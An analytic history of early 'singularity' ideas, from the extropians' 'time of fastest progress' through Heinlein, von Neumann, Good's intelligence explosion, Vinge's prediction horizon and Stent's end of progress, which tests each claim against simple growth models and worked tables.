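# The intelligence explosion and the "time of fastest progress" in early singularity writing

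## Growth curves and the question of a fastest moment

In the 1990s the extropians, a mostly American circle of futurists, defined the "singularity" as the one time in human history when technological progress is fastest. They reasoned that progress accelerates because it builds on itself, but that physical limits must eventually slow it, so its speed must peak at some point.

Krieger, Forste and colleagues give this definition in one short paragraph of *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. It requires only a curve that first steepens and later flattens. Unlike most later meanings of "singularity", it doesn't require an infinite quantity or a machine smarter than a person. Writers had disagreed for decades about whether technology follows such a curve before the extropians took up the question.

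### The extropians

Max More, a young philosopher from Bristol, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. Bell coined the title as an opposite to "entropy", and More later defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) described extropians as people who use technology to overcome genetic, biological, psychological, cultural and neurological limits. In practice, that meant life extension, cryonics, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and much free-market politics. According to the Ottawa Citizen (1995), extropians included programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

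Much of the arguing took place on an e-mail list founded in 1991. The Extropy Institute ran the list, and a series of conferences from 1994. Moravec, the roboticist, gave the keynote at the first, and Marvin Minsky of MIT gave it at the second. (The Institute's own founding date is uncertain: Extropy Institute's *Support our future* (2006), the letter announcing its closure, has 1990, and IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* has 1992.)

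The FAQ's singularity exists only if progress runs into limits, which is an unexpected condition in an extropian setting. "Boundless Expansion" stood first among the extropian principles, and More's 1997 leaflet was aimed at people willing to challenge the dogma of fixed limits to human achievement.

### Level, rate of progress and growth rate

In everyday use, "faster progress" can mean a higher rate of progress or a higher growth rate, and one can rise while the other falls. The *level*, X, is how much of something, such as knowledge, technology or economic output, there is at a given time. The *rate of progress*, X', is how much the level rises per unit of time. The *growth rate*, X'/X, is the rate of progress divided by the level, usually given as a percentage a year.

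Suppose a country's output goes from 100 to 103 to 106. Its rate of progress stays at 3 a year, while its growth rate falls from 3% to 2.9%. If output instead goes from 100 to 103 to 106.05, the country adds more in the second year than in the first, but its growth rate still falls slightly. Observers could then truthfully report either acceleration or a slowdown, depending on which measure they used.

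The time of fastest progress is the date when X' is greatest. It can differ from the date when X'/X is greatest, and on some curves the two dates are far apart.

### Growth without a ceiling

The simplest way to write down progress that feeds on itself is to make the rate of progress depend on the level already reached. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation

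X' = gX^φ

where X is knowledge, g is a positive constant and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, gX^(φ−1), and what happens next depends on whether φ lies below, at or above 1.

When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the level rises, so growth is slower than exponential. When φ equals 1, the growth rate is g at every level and every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level. Each doubling is then shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the curve would become infinite is its vertical asymptote.

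The case φ = 2 shows how the infinity arises. If X' = gX², then 1/X falls by the same amount, g, every year. A quantity that falls steadily from a positive value hits zero on a definite date, and when 1/X reaches zero, X is infinite. The solution is X = 1/(g(T−t)), where t is the present date and T the date of the asymptote. With a starting level of 1 and g = 0.02, T lies 50 years off. Here are the first three doublings for four values of φ, from the same start and with the same g:

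| φ | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | Rate of progress | Growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | constant | falls |
| ½ | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | rises | falls |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | rises | constant |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | rises | rises |

All four curves start out growing at 2% a year. They diverge only because their exponents differ, and the exponent is hard to estimate from a short run of data.

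Some economists have held that only φ = 1 can be right. Sandberg cites a 2007 paper on the growth of knowledge, which argues that knowledge should never become infinite in finite time and should approach zero only in the infinitely distant past. The first condition rules out φ above 1, and the second rules out φ below 1, because those curves start from zero at a finite date. Sandberg is unpersuaded because the argument assumes that the equation must hold for all time. A hyperbolic model could fit the present and near future well, then stop applying before the asymptote as factors outside the model take over. On that view, the infinity shows that the growth regime must change, not that anything will become infinite. This seems right, though it also means that the equation cannot describe what happens near the date of most interest.

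None of the curves in the table has a time of fastest progress. For any φ above 0, the rate of progress keeps rising for as long as the equation holds, even at φ = ½, where the growth rate declines throughout. At φ = 0 the rate of progress is constant, and with φ below 0 progress is fastest at the start. So evidence that growth has dropped below exponential is not evidence that progress has peaked or ever will.

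Physical limits do not necessarily produce a moment of fastest progress either. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so growth that depends on resources must eventually be no faster than that. Under cubic growth, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but the amount added each year keeps increasing.

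### Growth with a ceiling

A peak appears once the level has a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which Sandberg writes as

X' = r(K − X)X

where K is the ceiling and r a constant. For knowledge, K would be everything that there is to know, and the factor (K − X) stands for the growing difficulty of finding something new as less remains undiscovered. While X is small, K − X is nearly K, and the curve is all but exponential. As X nears K the factor shrinks towards zero and progress dies away.

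Take a ceiling of 100 and r = 0.001, so that growth begins at close to 10% a year:

| Level | Rate of progress (per year) | Growth rate (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.099 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 25 | 1.875 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 75 | 1.875 | 2.5% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 99 | 0.099 | 0.1% |

The rate of progress, (100 − X)X, equals 2,500 − (X − 50)², so it is highest when X is 50. This is the inflection point, where acceleration turns into deceleration. The growth rate falls throughout and has already halved by the time progress is fastest.

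The curve takes about 46 years to climb from 1 to 50. For roughly the first half of that time, while the level is below 10, the growth rate falls only from 9.9% to 9%. Anyone measuring noisy real data during that period would have trouble telling the curve from a pure exponential, and so would have trouble detecting the ceiling.

The halfway peak is specific to the logistic curve. If the hyperbolic case has the same ceiling (K = 100), so that X' = r(K − X)X², progress is fastest when X is about 67. The growth rate also has a peak in this case, which comes earlier, at X = 50. If technology feeds back on itself more strongly than in the exponential case, the highest growth rate and the fastest progress could therefore both be real historical events with different dates.

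Sandberg sorts the meanings of "technological singularity" into nine types and places the FAQ's definition under "inflexion point". He lists "infinite progress" as a separate type and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also notes that it is easier to argue for limits on resources than for limits on knowledge or culture. Known physics limits the information that one kilogram of matter in a space of about a metre can store to around 10^43 bits, which still leaves a great deal of room for growth. An S-curve for knowledge needs the further assumption that the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts.

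### Heinlein's four lines

Some forty years before the FAQ, the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein showed the choice between such curves in a single drawing. It appeared in "Where To?", an article he wrote for *Cosmopolitan* in 1949 and 1950. The magazine rejected the article, according to The Heinlein Archives' *Pandora's Box*, and *Galaxy Science Fiction* published it in February 1952. In the drawing, a solid line bends upward to show the past century of what Heinlein called human achievement: the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientific workers, the miles an average person travels in a year, and the growth of mathematics and of knowledge in general. Four dotted lines extend it into the future.

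On line 1, achievement stops. Heinlein attributed this projection to stubborn common sense, and compared it to the patent official who supposedly quit his job because everything had already been invented. Line 2 reaches a point of diminishing returns and flattens out. Line 3 is a straight line, tangent to the solid curve, that continues the present rate of progress. Heinlein granted that predicting even that much took a very daring mind. Line 4 rises ever more steeply, without end.

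Heinlein thought line 4 was correct because there was "no reason, mathematical, scientific, or historical" to expect any of the other three. He therefore told readers to expect at least eight times as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty. If the curve were exponential, a factor of eight would mean three doublings in half a century, or growth of about 4% a year. But he gave no equation, and as Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* points out, the graph has no numbers, so its exact shape is unknown. Line 4 could equally be an exponential, a hyperbola approaching an asymptote, or the slower curve for φ = ½.

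The argument is weak as it stands, because it puts the whole burden of proof on the people who expect a slowdown. Platt (1965) accepted that burden. He observed that many indices of technical achievement had been shooting up exponentially, like a colony of bacteria that doubles with every generation, and that such a colony slows as it begins to exhaust its nutrients. No curve of that kind can continue indefinitely in any field. The historical part of the claim is also open to question. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2018) objects that 1900 came at the end of a huge burst of invention, and that extending the graph back another couple of decades would have thrown the curve off completely.

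Heinlein expected electronic "brains" to speed up technical progress the way a war does, which might push the curve upward. He also described a "Crisis of the Librarian" that might slow progress. Human knowledge had become so disordered that a researcher might need a lifetime to find two known facts and derive a third from them. He did not discuss how this crisis would affect line 4.

His detailed forecasts for 2000 varied widely in accuracy. People did get a telephone small enough for a handbag, but not a fully explored solar system, a starship under construction or a cure for the common cold. One reading is that "human achievement" never followed a single curve, and that progress in transport slowed while communication kept advancing.

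Heinlein's drawing has no line that matches the extropians' claim. The three projections he rejected all leave the solid curve at the present day, so progress is never again faster than it was around 1952, while on line 4 it keeps getting faster. The FAQ's curve follows line 4 for some unknown stretch and then bends over like line 2, which puts the fastest moment in the future. Heinlein's reasons for expecting steeper progress soon count only against a bend that has already begun, so they don't count against the FAQ's curve.

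### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a leading mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

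That sentence is the whole report of the conversation, and it is Ulam's paraphrase. He put the preceding sentence in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one. He gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of the two men chose the word. The first draft, which Ulam sent off in December 1957, survives with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). It already contains the sentence as later printed, so the phrasing was not a late editorial error.

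Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann does not say what quantity was supposed to be singular, or when. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well behaved. The asymptote of a hyperbola is one example, called a pole. Near an *essential* singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If either man meant the term strictly, it suggests a future that cannot be predicted from the past more than it suggests infinitely fast progress, but perhaps "essential" was only an ordinary adjective. The phrase "gives the appearance of approaching" also leaves open whether the singularity is real. Most importantly, Ulam describes an end to human affairs in their familiar form, not to technological progress, which might keep accelerating afterward, level off, or be at its fastest at that moment.

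In the quoted sentence just before it, von Neumann worried that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and that people might come to care about different things. Progress could then slow because people had lost interest, even if no physical limit were near.

Heinlein had come close to the same thought earlier. In a letter of March 1946, which Broderick (2002) copied to the extropians' list in *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity*, Heinlein wrote that unless atomic war intervened, technical progress would accelerate so enormously that only short-range predictions had a chance of being accurate. This claim is about what forecasters can know, and it could hold on a hyperbola, an exponential or the steep middle of an S-curve. Neither the letter nor Ulam's sentence includes a mechanism that would bring progress to such a point. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed one in 1965.

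## Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) used the term "intelligence explosion" for the result of building a machine that designs better machines. He began the paper by claiming that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Much of the nearly sixty-page paper is about how the brain might store memories and meanings, because Good thought that nobody could design the machine without understanding more about the brain, human thought or both.

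The idea of an intelligence explosion is a few years older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to 1959, when Good said in a lecture that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Alan Turing had argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, but he expected them to do so by learning, not by building their own successors as in Good's account.

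### Good's argument step by step

The argument takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

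Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 works well for one generation. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it turns out to be ultraintelligent. It is a far better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their best effort, which is itself. (The exception is a machine that nothing could improve on. Its superiority as a designer could then only mean designing the same machine faster or more cheaply.)

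Step 4 requires the process to continue, but the definition doesn't show that it will, because it compares the machine only with people. Whether the second machine can improve on itself depends on two things that steps 1 to 3 don't settle: how much better a designer it is than the first, and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Two of Good's conclusions don't depend on an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpasses people at everything has left them far behind from the day they switch it on. If it also surpasses them at inventing, they no longer need to invent, even if the machine never designs a successor. The explosion adds the claim that improvement continues quickly, which Good supported with little more than the word "unquestionably".

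Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Let the first machine have a level of 100 on some scale of design ability, and let it spend two years designing a successor with a level of 150. Things could then continue in several ways:

| Each new machine | Each design takes | Third successor | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% better | half as long as the last | level 338 after 3.5 years | infinite level at year 4 |
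| 50% better | 2 years | level 338 after 6 years | exponential growth |
| 50% better | twice as long as the last | level 338 after 14 years | no ceiling, but progress slows |
| gains half as much as the last | 2 years | level 188 after 6 years | levels off at 200 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but only the top two rows resemble a runaway. In the third row, the rate of progress falls from 25 points a year to about 14 by the third design, even though each machine is 50% better than its predecessor. With gains of 50%, the rate of progress rises only if each design takes less than 1.5 times as long as the one before. The percentage growth rate rises only if design times shrink.

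The intelligence explosion depends on each generation of machines being able to build a better one, by a large enough margin and in a short enough time. Good did not spell out this premise, and later writers have debated at length whether it is likely to hold. Good gives no figure for the margin or the time, so his argument does not provide a growth curve, a ceiling or a date of fastest progress.

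Good did offer a date for the machine itself, judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces his note on the paper's origins, which lists talks in October 1962 and January 1963, a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The forecast then had about 36 years to come true, but the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. A forecast made at a little better than even odds can be reasonable and still fail. The failure is also almost no evidence about the explosion, because the machine that was supposed to start it had not been built.

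### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge first presented this view in *Technological Singularity* (1993), at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

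Vinge saw four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than a human's. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

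Vinge thought *intelligence amplification*, his name for the route through closer links between people and computers, looked much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. On this route, people use better tools to make still better ones and nobody builds a first ultraintelligent machine, so an explosion has no obvious starting date.

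Vinge expected progress to speed up for the same reason it did when humans appeared. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each solution in the world. People can run through possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring an equally large change. He saw no reason why these minds should not create still more intelligent ones, "on a still-shorter time scale".

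Those words add the condition on time that Good left out. If the gains do not diminish while the intervals shrink, the result is the growth in the top row of the table. Vinge called it "an exponential runaway", but that term strictly describes the row below.

Vinge's analogy is a reasonable argument for shorter design times but a weaker one for sustained gains, and he gave the reason himself. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. But he also asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. If it wouldn't, speed alone can shorten the wait for the next design without making that design any better. Vinge thought strong superhumanity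 was the better guide to the future, though he found it hard to describe precisely.

### The wall across the future

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", rather than this feedback. He thought science-fiction writers had run into it early because their job is to write specific stories about what technology will do. They had once set their most fantastic futures millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations ended at an "opaque wall" in the near future.

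Vinge's singularity is a prediction horizon, a date beyond which people living now can say nothing useful. It follows from superhuman intelligence, not from the speed of progress alone. In Vinge's reading, von Neumann was thinking only of normal progress, which Vinge believed would bring no more than a glut of technical riches. Asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, Vinge could offer only an analogy to the rise of humankind among the animals.

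However, Vinge's essay also forecasts that minds after the singularity will communicate at extremely high bandwidth, and that pieces of a self might be copied and merged. If those forecasts are useful, prediction becomes much harder after the singularity, which is a more defensible claim than saying it becomes impossible.

Sandberg observes that Vinge's essay uses several meanings of "singularity" at once. He finds three main groups of meanings in the wider literature: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. The extropians' meaning, the moment of fastest progress, does not fit any of them.

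### Hardware without designers

Vinge also tried to imagine the signs that a singularity was not going to happen. He drew on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than researchers generally believed, in which case existing hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

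Vinge wrote that the singularity might never come if that last group was right, or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, both critics of machine intelligence, was right. People would have some very powerful machines, but hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because they could not automate the design work that further improvements required. The period would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress".

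This outcome requires more than a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubled every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain would take 15 years and a ten-billionfold gain about 50, which would only postpone the singularity to the 2040s. Progress stalls only if hardware becomes too complicated for people to improve before machines can take over the job. The limit is then the ability of human designers, and much more powerful hardware may still be physically possible.

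Vinge also described a future without a singularity, in which progress accelerates and then levels off. That future has a time of fastest progress, so it contains a singularity by the extropians' definition.

### Stent's end of progress

Vinge compared this future to one that Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had described in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). Stent gave different reasons for it. He expected people to lose the desire for progress and some sciences to run out of deep questions.

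Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors who reviewed Stent's book in 1970, both described an argument in which progress limits itself. In Delbruck's summary, Stent held that progress had been accelerating for many millennia, but that people had formed the idea of progress only in the last couple of centuries, once change became fast enough to notice within a lifetime. Stent also held that there must be an upper limit, and that it was only decades away.

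Dickerson explained why Stent expected progress to level off soon and stop. Stent thought that the drive to master the outside world, which he called the will to power, thrives on economic insecurity. Progress makes life more secure, and people who grow up in security acquire less of the drive. Progress would therefore stop mainly because it had succeeded so well. Stent saw the hippies outside his laboratory as an early sign of this.

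Kirkus Reviews' 1969 notice of *The Coming of the Golden Age* attributes the fast-approaching end of progress to "an accelerating rate of success". The more strongly progress feeds on itself, the sooner it reaches any limit that depends on how much people have achieved rather than how long they have been at it. Suppose the will to progress gives out once the level reaches eight times today's. Starting from growth of 2% a year, that takes about 104 years on an exponential curve, but only 44 on the hyperbolic curve for φ = 2.

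The science journalist John Horgan extended this idea. According to Salon (1996), Stent's book had given him the fear behind his own *The End of Science*. Ten years after publishing that book, Horgan recalled in *The Final Frontier* the historian Henry Adams's observation that science accelerates because knowledge produces more knowledge. If science also has limits, Horgan reasoned, it might advance fastest just before reaching them.

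Progress is fastest at the very end only if growth continues at full strength right up to the ceiling. On a logistic curve, progress is fastest halfway to the ceiling, and the second half of the discoveries comes in more and more slowly. Horgan's own comparison, with the exploration of the Earth, suggests a gradual slowdown of this kind. He wrote that explorers have mapped all the continents, but every now and then somebody still stumbles on a new species of lemur.

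Stent's evidence that the limits were close was weaker than his logic. He believed that chemistry and biology had, or would soon have, no deep problems left. He thought physics and mathematics were open-ended, but physics was becoming too expensive and its aims were becoming less clear, and evolution might not have equipped the human brain for the future problems of mathematics. Dickerson complained that Stent was having it both ways, with chemistry and biology at a dead end because their subject matter is finite and physics because its subject matter is infinite.

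Dickerson based his better objection on the Neolithic Revolution, the beginning of farming around 9000 B.C. He imagined an official of the time who measured progress by the number of plants and animals domesticated. This official would have recorded a rapid burst and then something close to a halt. Yet farmers now produced more food than they needed, which allowed other people to live by making things, and cities and writing eventually followed. Progress had peaked, but only by the official's measure. The same objection applies to any claim to have found the time of fastest progress. Delbruck was kinder to the book and found Stent's case for an upper limit persuasively presented.

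Vinge reports that Stent allowed one exception to his projections, the development of greater-than-human intelligence. Such intelligence would remove some of Stent's obstacles more easily than others. A machine without a human childhood would not necessarily lose its drive in comfortable conditions, and a better brain might advance mathematics past the point where people get stuck. But if chemistry has only a finite number of deep questions, more intelligent chemists would run out of them sooner.

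### Vinge's second thoughts

By 2005 Vinge had moved the likely obstacle from hardware to software. Vinge (2005), in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, suggested that Murphy's Law might defeat Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Perhaps the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, S, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, H:

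S = c log H

where c is a constant. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware adds one unit to S, the next unit takes another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in all. When H grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so software gets better by the same amount each year. Decades of exponential hardware growth would then bring neither a runaway nor a peak in what computers can do.

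Progress slows if hardware also falters, and Vinge expected that it might. He listed the symptoms of such a failure as large software projects that fail, demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's Law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research. The last would reverse Good's feedback, because poor software would hold back hardware and slower hardware would hold back software. Vinge had set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* in such a world, where people depend on old software "thousands of years deep" and practise a kind of archaeology to use it.

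He proposed the logarithmic rule only as a possibility, and noted that a catastrophe might come first. He concluded that the singularity is not at all a sure thing, but is the most likely scenario that doesn't involve a catastrophe. He also said that "singularity" can mean, as in physics, a place where the rules change profoundly, and need not mean "a place where anything becomes infinite".

Vinge's singularity did not imply any particular speed either. In what he called a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He found reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and hardly any in a hard one, but he counted both as the singularity.

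### An explosion, a horizon and a fastest moment

An intelligence explosion is a mechanism in which minds or machines improve their own successors. A prediction horizon is a limit on what people at a given date can know about the future. The time of fastest progress is the point where a curve of progress is steepest, regardless of what produced the curve or whether anyone predicted it.

An intelligence explosion that remains predictable is the hardest case to construct, because nobody can easily foresee what a far greater intelligence would do. It is easier to construct with narrow machines, such as programs that design computer chips better than any person but can do nothing else. Suppose each generation of chips runs a better design program, which produces chips that are 50% better in two years. This is the feedback Good described, although the programs fall well short of his definition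 of ultraintelligence. Anyone could forecast the next chip from the last, and there would be no time of fastest progress while the pattern lasted.

Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, produces a horizon without an explosion. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If people are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines pass people after 45 years. From then on, people share the world with minds they can't predict, which is Vinge's reason for expecting a horizon. But the machines need not have improved themselves, and their rate of progress never changes. The crossing might still feel sudden, because people are better at noticing differences in intelligence near their own level than far below it.

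Stent's golden age includes a time of fastest progress but no superhuman minds, and he did not treat the period after the peak as unpredictable. He was confident enough to describe who would do the remaining work and how everyone else would pass the time.

All three can also occur together, on different dates. On the hyperbolic curve with a ceiling of 100, progress is fastest at level 67. If the curve starts at level 1 with growth of 2% a year, and machines pass people at level 10, the horizon arrives after about 46 years and progress is fastest less than six years later. Forecasters before the horizon would have trouble detecting the ceiling, as they would on the logistic curve.

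## The Extropian FAQ and its argument for a fastest moment

In the FAQ by Krieger and colleagues, the answer to "What is the Singularity?" is only seven sentences long. As a series of steps, it runs like this:

1. A new technology, such as agriculture, allows the population to grow.
2. A larger population has more brains at work, so it finds the next technology sooner.
3. Technological progress therefore accelerates, as it has throughout human history.
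4. This growth will slow down as technology approaches fundamental limits, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects).
5. There will therefore be a time when progress is most rapid.
6. That time comes once in human history, so it is a singular event.

The next paragraph of the FAQ contrasts the time of fastest progress, which has a fixed date, with Vinge's prediction horizon, which moves forward with the people looking at it.

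Step 5 does not follow from step 4, and step 6 does not quite follow from step 5. A stronger version of step 4 would fix most of the problem, but the FAQ gives little reason to believe that version.

### The surviving text

A selection from the FAQ survives on a personal website. Its compiler, who signs himself "rpm", last updated the page in January 2011. He lists six contributors and explains that their initials follow the answers they wrote. The two answers about the singularity have no initials, but neither do the answers on uploading and nanotechnology, so the omission isn't evidence of an outside author.

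Dani Eder, who is not among the six contributors, may have written one of the FAQ's two answers, "What is the Singularity?" and "When will the Singularity Occur?" *The Singularity*, a page of links that Sandberg compiled, lists the second as part of the Extropians FAQ, but separately lists a "What is the Singularity?" by Eder. The shared title doesn't show whether the FAQ's editors borrowed Eder's text or he answered the same obvious question under the same obvious title.

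The FAQ's answer about timing probably dates from about 1998, since it compares the brain with computers "in 1998" and its 300 MHz chip fits that year. The definition could be several years older. In October 1996 the mailing list's information file, which a member copied into *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, already referred newcomers to a FAQ. Parts of the text may be older than that, since one answer has past-tense examples about David Koresh, the cult leader who died in April 1993. By December 2000 members were rebuilding the FAQ, and Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ*, proposed new questions for it, such as whether extropianism is a cult. A year later Newstrom (2001), in *ExI: Announcing Extropy Institute's Transhumanist FAQ version 0.7*, told the list that the FAQ was back online.

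Sandberg's page also attributes the "fastest" definition to the FAQ, which helps confirm that the compiler did not add it himself. He did add other material, including a passage about events after the 1990s, when clock speeds stopped rising at about 5 GHz and the industry turned to multiple processors. Another passage is harder to date because it has no date or initials. According to this passage, important events in history crowd together towards the present, and the best fit is a curve like 1/(T−x), which becomes infinite at a date T in the near future. It ends with the caveat that the pattern might be an artefact of which events people remember. Such a curve has no fastest moment, so the passage fits poorly with the definition. Neither passage is good evidence of what extropians thought in the 1990s.

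### People, technology and more people

The loop in steps 1 to 3 is older than the FAQ. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) explains it with a population model by the physicist Heinz von Foerster. Suppose the world supports as many people as it can, and extra workers add nothing to output. Population can then grow only as fast as productivity does. Each person has a small chance of making a discovery that raises productivity. The first generation makes a few discoveries, which allow a slightly larger second generation, which makes slightly more discoveries. Each generation therefore grows at a slightly faster rate than the one before.

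The FAQ doesn't specify how strong this feedback is. We can measure technology, X, by the number of people it can support, so that the population is also X. If each person adds the same *amount* to technology every year, then X' = gX and growth is exponential. If each person improves existing technology by the same *percentage* every year, then X' = gX², which is the hyperbolic case. Inventors might also duplicate one another's work, so that four times as many people add only twice as much. Then X' = gX^½ and growth is slower than exponential.

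In all three cases the next technology arrives sooner than the last if each technology is an equal step up in X. Steps 1 to 3 therefore establish only that the exponent φ is above 0. They don't show whether φ is above or below 1, which determines whether the curve heads for infinity if unrestrained.

Step 1 is also obviously weaker today, because people in rich countries use new technology to live better and have fewer children. Sandberg notes that world population has not fitted a hyperbolic curve since 1970. If the loop depends on population, smaller families could slow it long before machines come near the speed of light. This would weaken any attempt to work out the date of the peak from physics, but not the FAQ's conclusion, which only requires that something slow the loop, whether or not it is a physical limit.

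Computers don't appear in any of the six steps. The FAQ's argument works even if all the inventors are human, whereas Good's explosion requires machines that take over the work of designing machines. If artificial intelligence turned out to be impossible, progress could still speed up, run into limits and slow down. Machines that invent would add to the number of brains at work, which could make the peak higher and change its date, but the argument for a peak would be the same.

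### What the limits have to do

Step 4 is about a "growth rate", which the FAQ doesn't distinguish from the rate of progress. If "growth rate" has its usual meaning of X'/X, step 5 doesn't follow.

The speed of light, the FAQ's first example of a limit, provides the counterexample. If technology grows in proportion to the volume that a civilisation can reach at light speed, it grows with the cube of time, so its percentage growth rate falls while progress keeps getting faster. After a hundred centuries of expansion, the percentage growth rate is a tenth of what it was after ten, but the civilisation adds a hundred times as much technology each century.

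The argument works if step 4 makes the stronger claim that the *rate of progress* will at some future date fall below today's rate and stay below it. If the rate changes without sudden jumps, it must reach a highest value between now and that date, and no later rate can exceed it. That highest value might be today's, so step 5 places the peak in the future only if progress is still accelerating now.

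A ceiling on technology almost guarantees that progress has a fastest moment, because it leaves only a finite amount of progress to make. But suppose progress came in one burst per decade, with each burst twice as fast as the last but only a quarter as long. Each burst would then add half as much as the one before. If the first added 1 unit, the total would never exceed 2, yet there would be no fastest burst. History is unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that a limit on the level of technology doesn't strictly imply a limit on the rate of progress.

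The list's members often framed the question as a choice between a curve that runs to infinity and a curve that levels off. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, a message of November 1996, one of them explained that some people took "singularity" to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others took it to mean an event horizon. Someone who finds an infinite rate absurd may conclude that progress must level off, and so must peak. But those are not the only two possibilities:

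| Course of progress | Infinite at a finite date? | A fastest moment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic growth without end | yes | no |
| Smooth approach to a ceiling | no | yes |
| Exponential growth without end | no | no |
| Growth with the cube of time | no | no |
| Hyperbolic growth that turns exponential | no | no |
| Endless surges, each faster than the last | no | no |
| Acceleration, then permanent collapse | no | yes |

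The first row has no fastest moment because every rate before the asymptote is followed by a higher one, and the rate at the asymptote is undefined.

Sandberg and *singularity as phase transition* (2011) both defend hyperbolic curves by arguing that the infinity only marks a date by which growth must switch to a different mode. The fifth row limits what follows from this defence, because the new mode need not be a slower one. For example, a hyperbolic curve that starts at level 1 with growth of 2% a year reaches level 50 after 49 years, when it is growing at 100% a year. If growth then stays at 100% a year for good, the trend has broken and nothing becomes infinite, but progress never slows down.

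In a list message, *RE: Constraints on the "singularity"*, the technologist Ramez Naam (1997) described technology as growing in surges. It grows at an amazing rate until it approaches the boundaries of current theory, then slows until somebody proposes a better theory and rapid growth begins again. Each round has its own fastest moment, but history as a whole has one only if the rounds don't keep getting faster. If two rounds tie for the record, the event described as singular in step 6 happens twice.

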